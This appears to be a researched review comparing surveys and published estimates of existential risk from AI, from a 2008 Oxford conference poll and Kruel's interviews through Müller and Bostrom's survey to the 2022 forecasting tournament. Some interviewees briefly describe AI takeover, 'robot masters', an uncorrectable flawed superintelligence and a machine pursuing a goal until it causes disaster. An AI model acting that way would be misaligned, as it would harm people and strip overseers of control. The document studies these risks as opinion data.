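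Respondents divided their probability among five possible consequences of creating such a machine, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". They put most weight on the two extremes. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave high probabilities to both ends, so the pattern was not just a split between optimists and pessimists. These respondents seem to have expected the machine to matter enormously without knowing whether the outcome would be good or bad. One participant suggested that both could happen together, with great benefits and an extraordinary need for control. Sandberg and Bostrom chart the answers without stating averages, so the poll gives no figure to compare with the 5%.

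The respondents included six philosophers, eight people in AI and robotics, and eight in computer science and engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between respondents from different fields, either in the outcomes they expected or in their confidence that IBM's Watson would win a television quiz the following month. But the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence that the fields agreed. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an assumed figure), the averages for philosophers and AI researchers would have had to differ by about 29 points for a standard test to find the difference significant. Averages of 30% for the philosophers and 10% for the AI researchers, for example, would not have differed significantly.

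The poll offers a little support for the AGI-09 respondents' view that the developer matters. People who thought an open-source project was more likely to build the first human-level AI also tended to give a higher probability to an extremely good result (a correlation of 0.64). This was one of only three correlations that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing about 120 pairs of answers. However, the correlation may only reflect a tendency for optimists to like open-source software.

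Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", partly because groups of colleagues had come to the conference together and probably thought alike. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* adds that a conference about the effects of AI attracts researchers who expect those effects soon.

### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed researchers a list of questions and published their replies in full. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series from 2011 to 2013. *Kruel AI Interviews* (AI Impacts, 2014) reports 37 interviewees and gives 2012 as the probable end date. Kruel had no formal sampling plan and wrote to highly cited researchers, people with Wikipedia entries, people he found by searching for technical terms, and anyone his readers suggested.

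He asked how likely it was that "badly done AI" would cause human extinction, and defined the term as general AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. Most interviewees thought extinction implausible, but their answers covered nearly the whole scale.

| Interviewee | Answer on extinction from badly done AI |
|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." |
| Paul Cohen | Near zero |
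| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century |
| Tim Finin | 0.1% |
| Abram Demski | About 0.1% |
| Brandon Rohrer | Less than 1% |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1% |
| Donald Loveland | 95% eventually, as artificial life replaces humans |
| Michael Dyer | 100% for loss of human dominance, no figure for extinction |

Dyer and Loveland looked much further ahead than the others. Dyer thought people would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. Loveland expected artificial minds to succeed humans in the ordinary course of evolution, but he felt that humans were safe from an AI takeover this century, so he would have counted as an optimist in a survey with a deadline of 2100.

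Several interviewees disliked the question. Kevin Korb pointed out that the probability of human extinction at some time is 1, and Kruel then added "within 100 years" to the question. In *Q&A with Experts on Risks from AI 3*, Pei Wang replied that it made little sense to speak of a probability. J. Storrs Hall called extinction unlikely but not inconceivable, and expected that if it happened, the AI would be part of a military doomsday device. His scenario is much closer to war than to the runaway superintelligence the Oxford audience had heard about.

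Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, expected superintelligence but saw very little danger in it. He gave a 90% chance that machines would do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people by 2100, and a 90% chance that such a machine could make itself vastly superhuman within five years. Multiplying these gives an 81% chance of superintelligence by around the end of the century. He put the chance of human extinction by AI at only 0.01%, which implies that a superintelligence would have about one chance in 8,000 of ending humanity.

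Demski, then a doctoral student, multiplied five rough probabilities: that the AI would have long-term goals of its own (0.1), that nobody would have socialised it (0.1), that it would find spare computing power on the internet (0.9), that its goals would be very bad for humans (0.5) and that it would have no equally capable rivals (0.1). He rounded the product, 0.00045, up to 0.001 to allow for other routes to disaster. The version he first published mistakenly included an extra factor of 0.1, which made the result ten times lower, until a reader noticed. Demski also doubted his method, because he had listed only reasons for the risk to be small and each one lowered the answer, a temptation that anyone who builds a fault tree for AI faces.

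#### How interviewees compared AI with other risks

In the early interviews, Kruel also asked whether the risks from AI outweighed other existential risks, such as those from advanced nanotechnology. He then asked which risk most threatened the interviewee's own long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce it. Most of those who made a comparison put something else ahead of AI:

- Nilsson named nuclear terrorism, followed by global warming and other environmental problems.
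- Hayes worried most about global warming, and thought nanotechnology could change the physical environment in ways that AI could not.
- Rohrer named new variants of existing viruses and bacteria.
- Demski named another world war, and placed AI below global warming.
- William Uther found developments in biology much more worrying than AI.
- Hector Levesque considered AI risks smaller than others.
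- Finin and Peter Bentley simply answered no.

Leo Pape had no idea how to compare the risks. Kruel also interviewed Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who was an exception and ranked AI first. Kruel later dropped the comparison from his questions.

Some of the interviewees were not comparing chances of extinction, so their answers do not necessarily contradict the 2008 ranking. Hayes thought global warming might destroy civilisation without making humans extinct. Nuclear terrorism, Nilsson's main worry, ranked last in 2008 as a cause of extinction, but above AI as a cause of at least a million deaths. Kruel's wording encouraged such answers, because a disaster far short of extinction would ruin most people's long-term goals.

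LessWrong readers complained that many of the researchers had the wrong danger in mind. Uther discussed machines that hunt people down, as in the Terminator films, and wrote that an off switch would usually solve the problem. He thought AI was more likely to go wrong as it does in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", where an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. He found this less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone, though Yudkowsky's argument at Oxford had not depended on malice.

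Greater familiarity with the argument may raise people's estimates on average, but some of the sceptics already knew it. Wang and Hall had worked on general AI for years. Wang compared the demand for provably friendly AI to asking the Wright brothers to prove that aeroplanes were safe before building one. Demski had heard the case for existential risk from Yudkowsky by telephone and still gave an estimate of 0.1%.

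Kruel also published some anonymous refusals. One expert called speculation about AI a waste of time because no existing technique seemed likely to produce truly human-like intelligence. Others said they lacked the expertise or that their employers would not let them take part. The 37 interviewees were therefore people willing to discuss the subject in public, though some said only that it was silly.

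### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The largest of these polls was the one that the philosopher Vincent Müller ran with Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. They sent an online form to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses, a rate of 31%:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in 2011, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy
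- AGI: people who had attended two conferences on general AI at Oxford in December 2012
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers
- TOP100: the 100 living AI authors with the most citations

Müller and Bostrom avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would put some people off. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and divide 100% among five descriptions of its overall long-run impact on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the mean answers.

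| Group | Responses | Extremely good | On balance good | Roughly neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
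| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom summarise this as a chance of about one in three that the development turns out "bad" or "extremely bad". The figure depends heavily on who replied, because the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and rated existential catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did.

The AGI group also put 52% of its probability on the two most extreme outcomes, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors, who gave the most probability to "on balance good". Attendees at the Winter Intelligence conference had also favoured the extremes the year before. The AGI group gave good outcomes a total of 53% and existential catastrophe 24%, which helps to explain how most people at AGI-11 could call AGI a net positive.

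Müller and Bostrom call the PT-AI and AGI groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical". "Theoretical" is a slightly odd label for the AGI group, because they also write that the vast majority of its members do technical work. The difference between the theoretical and technical groups' estimates may have more to do with an interest in general AI than with a lack of practical experience.

Disagreement about how quickly AI would improve explains only part of the gap. The AGI group's median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence was 90%, compared with 50% for the most-cited authors. But the PT-AI and Greek groups gave similar medians, 60% and 55%, and the PT-AI group rated existential catastrophe three times as likely as the Greek group did.

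The answer boxes may have raised the figures. A respondent with no firm opinion who spreads 100% evenly over five boxes gives 20% to existential catastrophe, close to the overall mean of 18%. The same person might have answered 1% to a direct question. Some respondents may also have chosen "extremely bad" while thinking of something milder, since "existential catastrophe" appeared only in brackets.

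#### People who did not reply

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether invitees who had not responded felt the same way. They picked 28 of them, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email. The three who replied did not predict unusually late dates for high-level machine intelligence, but Müller and Bostrom report no comparison of their views on catastrophe.

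Non-response could matter a good deal. If the 71 of the 100 most-cited authors who did not reply had all put the chance of existential catastrophe at zero, the mean for all 100 would have been about 2% instead of 8%. That is an extreme assumption, and some of them were probably too busy to reply.

### Comparing the answers with the 5% from 2008

Müller and Bostrom also asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which makes it possible to turn their conditional figures into rough unconditional ones. The median respondent gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2075. Using 90% as a slightly low estimate for 2100:

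P(existential catastrophe from AI) ≈ 0.90 × 0.18 ≈ 16%

The same calculation for each group gives a wide range.

| Group | Median year for a 90% chance | Existential catastrophe, if built | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2080 | 18% | about 16% |
| AGI | 2065 | 24% | about 22% |
| EETN | 2093 | 6% | about 5% |
| TOP100 | 2070 | 8% | about 7% |
| All | 2075 | 18% | about 16% |

The overall product is about three times the 2008 median, but it covers existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. Müller and Bostrom asked about impact "in the long run", so some of the catastrophes respondents had in mind could come after 2100. They also told respondents to assume, when choosing dates, that science would continue without major disruption, but a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause such a disruption.

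Suppose there is an 80% chance of no such disruption, 70% of the catastrophes come before 2100, and half of them involve extinction. These figures are invented, but none is outlandish. They reduce 16% to about 4.5%, almost the same as the 2008 median, and the most-cited authors' 7% to about 2%.

The calculation also combines a median date with a mean probability of catastrophe, and the mean may be much higher than the typical answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was more than three times the median. If the ratio was similar in 2013, the typical respondent gave existential catastrophe a probability of about 6%, and the result would be about 5% even without the other adjustments. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymous raw data online, so anyone can replace this guess with the real median.

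Multiplying group averages also assumes that people who expected AI early feared it as much as people who expected it late. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of the medians, and 28 respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 90%. A different sample could have lowered the first factor considerably. At a 2006 conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 people said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. If a group like that gave human-level AI only a 50% chance by 2100 and agreed with the most-cited authors about the danger, its product would be 4%.

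### Did AI specialists and catastrophe researchers agree?

The AI specialists in the Müller and Bostrom survey and the participants at Oxford gave fairly similar estimates of the risk. The answers from the two groups with no obvious interest in catastrophe, the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, give products of 5% and 7%. Adjusting for extinction and timing would probably bring both below the 2008 median, but a factor of two or three is small for guesses of this kind. Most of the specialists Kruel interviewed gave far lower figures, often below 1%. Some of that difference may come from the format, since they wrote their own answers instead of filling in a row of five boxes.

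The surveys provide much less evidence of agreement that AI belonged at the top of a list of extinction risks. Only Kruel asked specialists to compare AI with other risks. Legg agreed with the 2008 ranking, but most of the others chose war, disease, terrorism or the climate, and several were thinking of disasters short of extinction. The other polls would not have shown whether someone who accepted a 5% risk from AI still ranked it below engineered pandemics.

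The widest gap in Müller and Bostrom's data is among people who work on AI, and it corresponds to which conferences they attended. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki meeting, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted those at Oxford. As in 2008, the attendees' higher estimates could reflect either knowledge of the subject or a worry that had led them to attend. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the Greek and most-cited groups would not know them. Those groups are therefore the better test of opinion outside their circle, although 295 of the 350 people in them did not answer.

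## Orderings by single authors, a readers' poll and a foundation report

Apart from the Oxford participants and Kruel's interviewees, only a few others in this period ranked AI against other dangers. Bostrom ranked the most likely causes of sudden extinction in 2002, readers of the LessWrong blog voted on the most likely disaster, and a Swedish foundation published a table of probabilities in 2015. Other writers estimated the total risk without ranking its causes.

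### Estimates of the total

Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at 40%. John Leslie was a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, and his book *The End of the World* came out the following month. He first guessed about 5%, after considering nuclear and biological war, damage to the ozone layer, greenhouse warming and several more unusual dangers. He then raised the estimate because of the "doomsday argument", which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised.

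By Leslie's count, roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today are fairly ordinary members of the species. If it lasts many more centuries, they may be only one in 10,000 of all the humans who will ever live, which would make their position in history very unusual. Leslie thought people should be reluctant to believe they are so unusual, and should therefore expect an early end. In Bayesian terms:

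odds of early extinction after the argument = odds before × (1/10 ÷ 1/10,000)

A 5% risk of extinction is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 1,000 gives about 53 to 1, or a 98% chance. Leslie stopped at 40%, which multiplies the odds by only about 13, so he can't have fully applied this simple version of the argument.

Many philosophers reject the argument. *Apocalypse not just now*, a review in the London Review of Books, called it a "probabilistic illusion". Bostrom thought it might be sound in theory but a mistake to apply to humanity's actual situation. Without it, Leslie's estimate falls back to 5% over five centuries, or about 1% per century.

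The book's estimate of the risk was slightly lower than the article's. In Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell quotes Leslie as putting the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies a risk perhaps as low as 30%. Bracewell complains that Leslie catalogued more than twenty dangers and then just stated a total he felt inclined to believe. Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks because the total could not exceed 100%, but that is a problem only if the risks are added. Two independent risks of 60% add up to 120%, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 84%.

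Leslie's catalogue, which doesn't seem to be ordered by probability, includes "disasters connected with computers". In his article, he expected runaway nanotechnology to be two or three centuries away and saw ordinary computers as the nearer threat, because they helped to control nuclear weapons and because important information systems might break down. AI researchers often expected machines to overtake humans during the coming century, and Leslie noted that several thought it might be good if machines then replaced everybody. He doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and without consciousness their lives would not be worth living. Leslie listed AI among extinction risks nine years before the Future of Humanity Institute existed.

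People often misreport an estimate that the astronomer Martin Rees published in 2003. Crispin Tickell, who later gave the keynote lecture at the 2008 conference, quotes Rees in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* as giving odds "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive the century. In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and thought it unlikely that everyone would die. Yet a bookseller's blurb, QBD's *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, gave "our species" a 50/50 chance. The publishers encouraged this mistake by using the blurb's title as the subtitle of one British edition and "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival" as the subtitle of another edition.

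A setback on Rees's scale is closer to the 2008 survey's middle threshold, a billion deaths, than to extinction. Combining the survey's medians for a billion deaths as if the risks were independent, without counting nuclear wars twice, gives about 50%, close to Rees's estimate. The match is partly luck, since a billion deaths isn't the same as the end of a civilisation, but it suggests that Rees was not much gloomier than the participants at Oxford.

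Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame for this estimate and called it his subjective opinion.

| Source | What the figure covers | Period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie's article | Human extinction | 500 years | 40% |
| Leslie's book | Human extinction | 500 years | 30% |
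| Bostrom | Existential disaster | No date | At least 25% |
| Rees | Severe setback to civilisation | This century | About 50% |
| 2008 survey | Human extinction | By 2100 | 19% |

These figures differ more than they appear to. If the risk is constant, Leslie's 30% is about 7% per century, roughly a third of the risk the Oxford participants expected by 2100. None of the three writers assigned a share of his total to AI.

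### Bostrom's list of 2002

In the same paper, Bostrom listed eleven "bangs", his term for disasters that would cause sudden extinction. He wrote that he had tried to rank them roughly by how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life from Earth, but he offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim. The table shows his order beside the medians that the Future of Humanity Institute published six years later.

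| Bostrom's place | Scenario | 2008 median for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | 5% |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | 1% |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation we are living in | No row |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | 5% |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | 2% |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | 0.5% |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | No row |
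| 8 | Physics disasters | No row |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | 0.05% |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | No row |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | No row |

The third-ranked scenario comes from Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation, in which case whoever runs it could shut it down.

Six of the scenarios have a matching row in the survey. All but nuclear war come in the same order in both, with nanotechnology weapons and AI tied in the survey. If the two orders were unrelated, those five risks would match about one time in 60. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because any of the six could have been the exception. Counting those possibilities too, a match at least as good would happen by chance at most about one time in twelve.

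The match has two obvious explanations. Bostrom and the participants may have weighed the same arguments and independently reached the same conclusions, which would be mildly reassuring. Or many of the participants may have got their opinions from Bostrom or from people he had learned from. Several facts support the second explanation. Bostrom helped to design the survey and organise the conference, and he thanks Robin Hanson and Mike Treder, who both lectured there, for comments on the 2002 paper. He also thanks Ćirković, his later co-editor, and Leslie. He had presented a draft in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology. That audience would have been more likely than most to take the risk he ranked first seriously.

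The participants did, however, move nuclear war from second place in Bostrom's ordering of the six risks to fourth. Bostrom had ranked it high largely because nobody could be sure that a nuclear war would leave survivors, its effects on the climate were uncertain, and future arms races might produce bigger arsenals than those of the Cold War. The speakers on nuclear weapons in 2008 were more confident that some people would survive, and participants who believed them would have lowered their estimates.

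Bostrom's ranking of superintelligence in fourth place also understates his concern about it, because that ranking covers only sudden extinction. Another of his categories, "shrieks", covers futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. There he ranked a takeover by a copied human mind first and a flawed superintelligence second. A ranking of all existential catastrophes might therefore have put AI higher. Even so, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other dangers, especially those of nanotechnology.

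He also described a "good-story bias" that could distort anyone's ranking. People see many films in which heroes defeat robot warriors and hardly any in which humanity suddenly dies out, so the first outcome feels more realistic. Correcting for this bias could lower someone's estimate of the risk from AI if they had imagined killer robots, and raise it if they had imagined a superintelligence that wins immediately. The 2008 form had no question about which of these a participant had in mind.

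### The LessWrong readers' polls

LessWrong grew out of the blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky had shared, and its core reading was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays. Readers answered surveys about themselves and their beliefs, including which disaster they feared most. In the 2012 survey, they chose the one "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". That threshold is higher than the 2008 survey's billion deaths but short of extinction, since about 700 million people could survive.

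The 2011 percentages below come from the vote counts in *2011 Survey Results* (2011).

| Disaster | 2011 (1,090 responses) | 2012 (1,195 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| Ecological or environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% |
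| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% |

AI came second in 2011, 14 votes behind engineered pandemics, a gap small enough to be chance. In 2012 it came third, 112 votes behind them.

These respondents were readers rather than experts. In 2011 their average age was 27 and 43% of them were students. Only 43 worked in AI and five in medicine, so the poll's result on pandemics reflects almost no specialist knowledge. Working with computers doesn't seem to have made much difference to the answers. When one reader sorted them by profession, 14.4% of respondents in computing had chosen AI and 23.7% an engineered pandemic.

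Another reader combined three measures of commitment to the site for the 2011 survey: how long people had been members, how much of the Sequences they had read, and their "karma", a score based on other users' votes. According to the analysis in the comments on *2011 Survey Results*, people who scored higher were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest risk. As with the conference audience, Yudkowsky's arguments may have persuaded people, or people who already agreed with him may have stayed longer. More than four in five respondents did not choose AI, even though Yudkowsky had largely created the site.

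A vote is a cruder measure than a probability. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance and an engineered pandemic a 6% chance votes for the pandemic, and the poll doesn't record the 5%. Splitting a risk into separate options also matters more in a vote, because the options compete with each other. The two kinds of pandemic together had 26% of the vote in 2011 and 31% in 2012, far more than any other risk.

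The readers' low ranking of nanotechnology is harder to explain this way. The Oxford participants had rated it at least as dangerous as AI both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which fall on either side of the 90% threshold. On LessWrong it got about a quarter as many votes as AI in 2011 and under a third as many in 2012. Respondents who voted for something else may still have thought it fairly dangerous, but very few can have considered it the greatest danger.

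The 2011 respondents also gave a median estimate of 80% for humanity's chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster on this scale, which implies a 20% risk. The 2012 median was the same. This is close to the 19% from Oxford, but the readers were probably less pessimistic, since they were judging a disaster that people could survive.

### The Global Challenges Foundation's table

Dennis Pamlin of the Global Challenges Foundation and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* in February 2015. For most of the risks, they gave one probability for an "infinite impact" and another for reaching an "infinite threshold". An infinite impact is either the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers. The infinite threshold is a lesser disaster that could start a chain of events leading to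 an infinite impact. Where they put a number on the threshold, it is about two billion people killed or suffering.

The figures cover a hundred years, except those for climate change, which cover two hundred. The last column is the second probability divided by the first.

| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Impact ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 100% |
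| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1.3% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1.5% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | None | n/a |

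They found no estimates for a collapse of the global economic and political system, and gave none for bad global governance.

Pamlin and Armstrong collected existing estimates and chose what they considered the best current figure for each risk, without running a new survey or building a model. They listed their sources but didn't show how they had derived the figures from them. They admitted that the quality of the estimates ranged from rigorous calculations for asteroids to "guesstimates by interested experts" for AI, and that some figures might change by orders of magnitude. They also rated each risk on how well people understood the steps leading to disaster, how much data existed, and what sort of estimates were available.

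AI was the only risk with a range. Pamlin and Armstrong considered it the least understood risk. Nobody could describe in detail a working AI of the dangerous kind or the path to one from existing technology, and the only estimates came from a small group that included many people "with a passion for AI". A range starting at zero allows for the possibility that such a machine will never exist. Pamlin and Armstrong explained more clearly why both columns have the same range, saying that most experts assumed an AI able to cause a disaster on the threshold scale could also cause an infinite impact.

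Their two sources for the AI range were the 2008 Oxford survey and a 2013 blog post by Kruel about the chances of friendly and unfriendly AI. The middle of the range is 5%, the same as the survey's median for extinction by AI. This may be a coincidence, since they don't say what they took from either source.

The survey was also among their sources for nanotechnology and synthetic biology, but their estimates for both were much lower. The Oxford median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons was 5%, five hundred times their 0.01%. For engineered pandemics it was 2%, two hundred times their figure for synthetic biology. Their figures should if anything have been higher than the survey's, because an infinite impact includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. They cite other work on both subjects, including a 2008 book on nanotechnology risks among others, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*,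 by the Russian researcher Alexey Turchin. But they don't explain why they discounted the Oxford guesses so heavily for these two risks and hardly at all for AI.

AI's lead depends on that choice. If they had also divided the survey's 5% for AI by five hundred, AI would have tied with nanotechnology, synthetic biology and climate change at 0.01%. Within the range they printed, AI ranks first at any value above 0.1% and last at zero.

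The last column resembles the 2008 results, in which AI had the same median for extinction as for a billion deaths. For pandemics, the chance of an infinite impact is 50,000 times smaller than the chance of passing the threshold, because Pamlin and Armstrong expected a disease to leave buildings, machines and ecosystems intact for the survivors. For nuclear war, the ratio is one in a thousand. They cite Luke Oman's estimate for extinction by nuclear winter, which is at least ten times lower, possibly because their figure also includes permanent collapse.

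### How independent the sources are

The five orderings put AI and its main rivals in these places.

| Ordering | AI | Nanotechnology weapons | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 (11 risks) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Oxford survey, 2008 (8 risks) | =1 | =1 | 4 | 5 |
| LessWrong readers, 2011 (8 risks) | 2 | =7 | 1 | 3 |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 (8 risks) | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
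| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 (9 risks) | 1, unless close to zero | =3 | =3 | 6 |

The LessWrong and 2015 lists put every kind of nanotechnology disaster in one category.

AI is in the top four of each list, except at the lowest end of the 2015 range. Because the groups behind the five lists overlapped, this is weaker evidence of a widespread opinion than if they had been separate. Bostrom wrote the 2002 list, helped to run the 2008 survey, and arranged for the Future of Humanity Institute to work on the 2015 report. In that report, Pamlin and Armstrong also thank Sandberg, Ord, Müller and Drexler, along with Baum, who helped with the method for choosing the twelve risks. They held one of their two workshops at the institute and the other at the London office of the insurer Munich Re, where finance experts discussed which risks to include but did not supply the figure for AI.

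The LessWrong readers had the least formal connection to Oxford, but many of them had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky, who had also given the only lecture on AI at the 2008 conference. Kruel's interviews and blog posts came from the same community. The overlap continued in later work, as Pamlin and Armstrong had thanked ÓhÉigeartaigh, who reviewed extinction risks in 2025.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If several estimates are equally good, and the errors of any two have the same correlation r, then averaging n of them is only as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

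n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.6, an invented but plausible figure, are worth about as much as 1.5 independent ones. Adding more estimates from the same circle barely helps, because even an unlimited number would never be worth more than 1.7 independent ones.

Nanotechnology's ranking is some evidence that the later groups formed their own judgments. Many of the same people had warned about both nanotechnology and AI, often in the same papers. If the LessWrong readers had repeated the 2002 and 2008 rankings, nanotechnology would have stayed near the top, but it dropped almost to the bottom while AI stayed high. The readers may have judged the two arguments separately and found the one about AI stronger. Or they may have followed the community's leading writers in losing interest in nanotechnology.

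Leslie and Rees have the best claim to independence from the Oxford group. Leslie wrote before Bostrom's paper, and Rees, an astronomer who relied on experts in other fields, was well established before the group formed. Their work confirms that serious people outside the group thought humanity was in considerable danger. But neither ranked the dangers, so their work can't confirm that AI belonged near the top.

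## How the 2008 ranking compares with the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people to estimate several extinction risks and rewarded them for doing so carefully. AI again ranked first for extinction, though at a lower probability than at the 2008 Oxford conference, and molecular nanotechnology no longer had its own question.

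The economist Ezra Karger runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier research identified the superforecasters. Karger says in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that he and Tetlock applied for a grant in 2021. Ord had recently published his estimates, and some people were claiming to have foreseen the COVID-19 pandemic. When Karger looked for earlier figures, he found a survey from a conference where people had "really quickly written down their forecasts". He didn't name it, but the description fits the 2008 survey.

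### How the tournament worked

The 89 superforecasters had either earned that label in a 2015 study or since done best in short-range tournaments held by the company Good Judgment. The other 80 participants were experts. The organisers found them through advertisements and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that worked on existential risk. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, 13 in nuclear risk and 14 in biological risk.

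These experts were not a representative sample of their fields. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. The notice *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to apply. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that quotes the tournament report.

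In the first stage, participants made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups could argue. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all.

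*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions in the tournament. Every participant had to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction from AI and from nuclear weapons by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers also gave each participant a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost.

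The tournament's organizers kept extinction by disease out of the debate because they feared that discussing how a pathogen could kill everyone might give somebody dangerous ideas. Participants estimated that risk only in surveys before and after the tournament.

#### Scoring forecasts for 2100

The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations. They could also reward accuracy on questions about the next few years, but forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The Future of Humanity Institute published that paper in the same technical report series as the 2008 survey.

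The XPT used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who best predicted the others' answers received the highest scores. Suppose one participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, but predicts medians of 0.5% from the superforecasters and 4% from the AI experts. A second participant puts the chance at 0.4% and predicts medians of 5% and 10%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the first participant would score better, even though their own estimate was far above both.

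Reciprocal scoring relies on the assumption that people who think hard about a question are also good at predicting what other careful people will conclude. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions. It is unknown whether they are more accurate about 2100.

#### The two thresholds

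Karger says the organisers spent about six months on definitions, and that the definition of an AI catastrophe was about three pages long. A catastrophe meant that a given cause killed more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Extinction meant that nobody survived or that the world's population fell below 5,000. By this rule, the Toba eruption would count as an extinction if it did reduce humanity to about 4,000 people.

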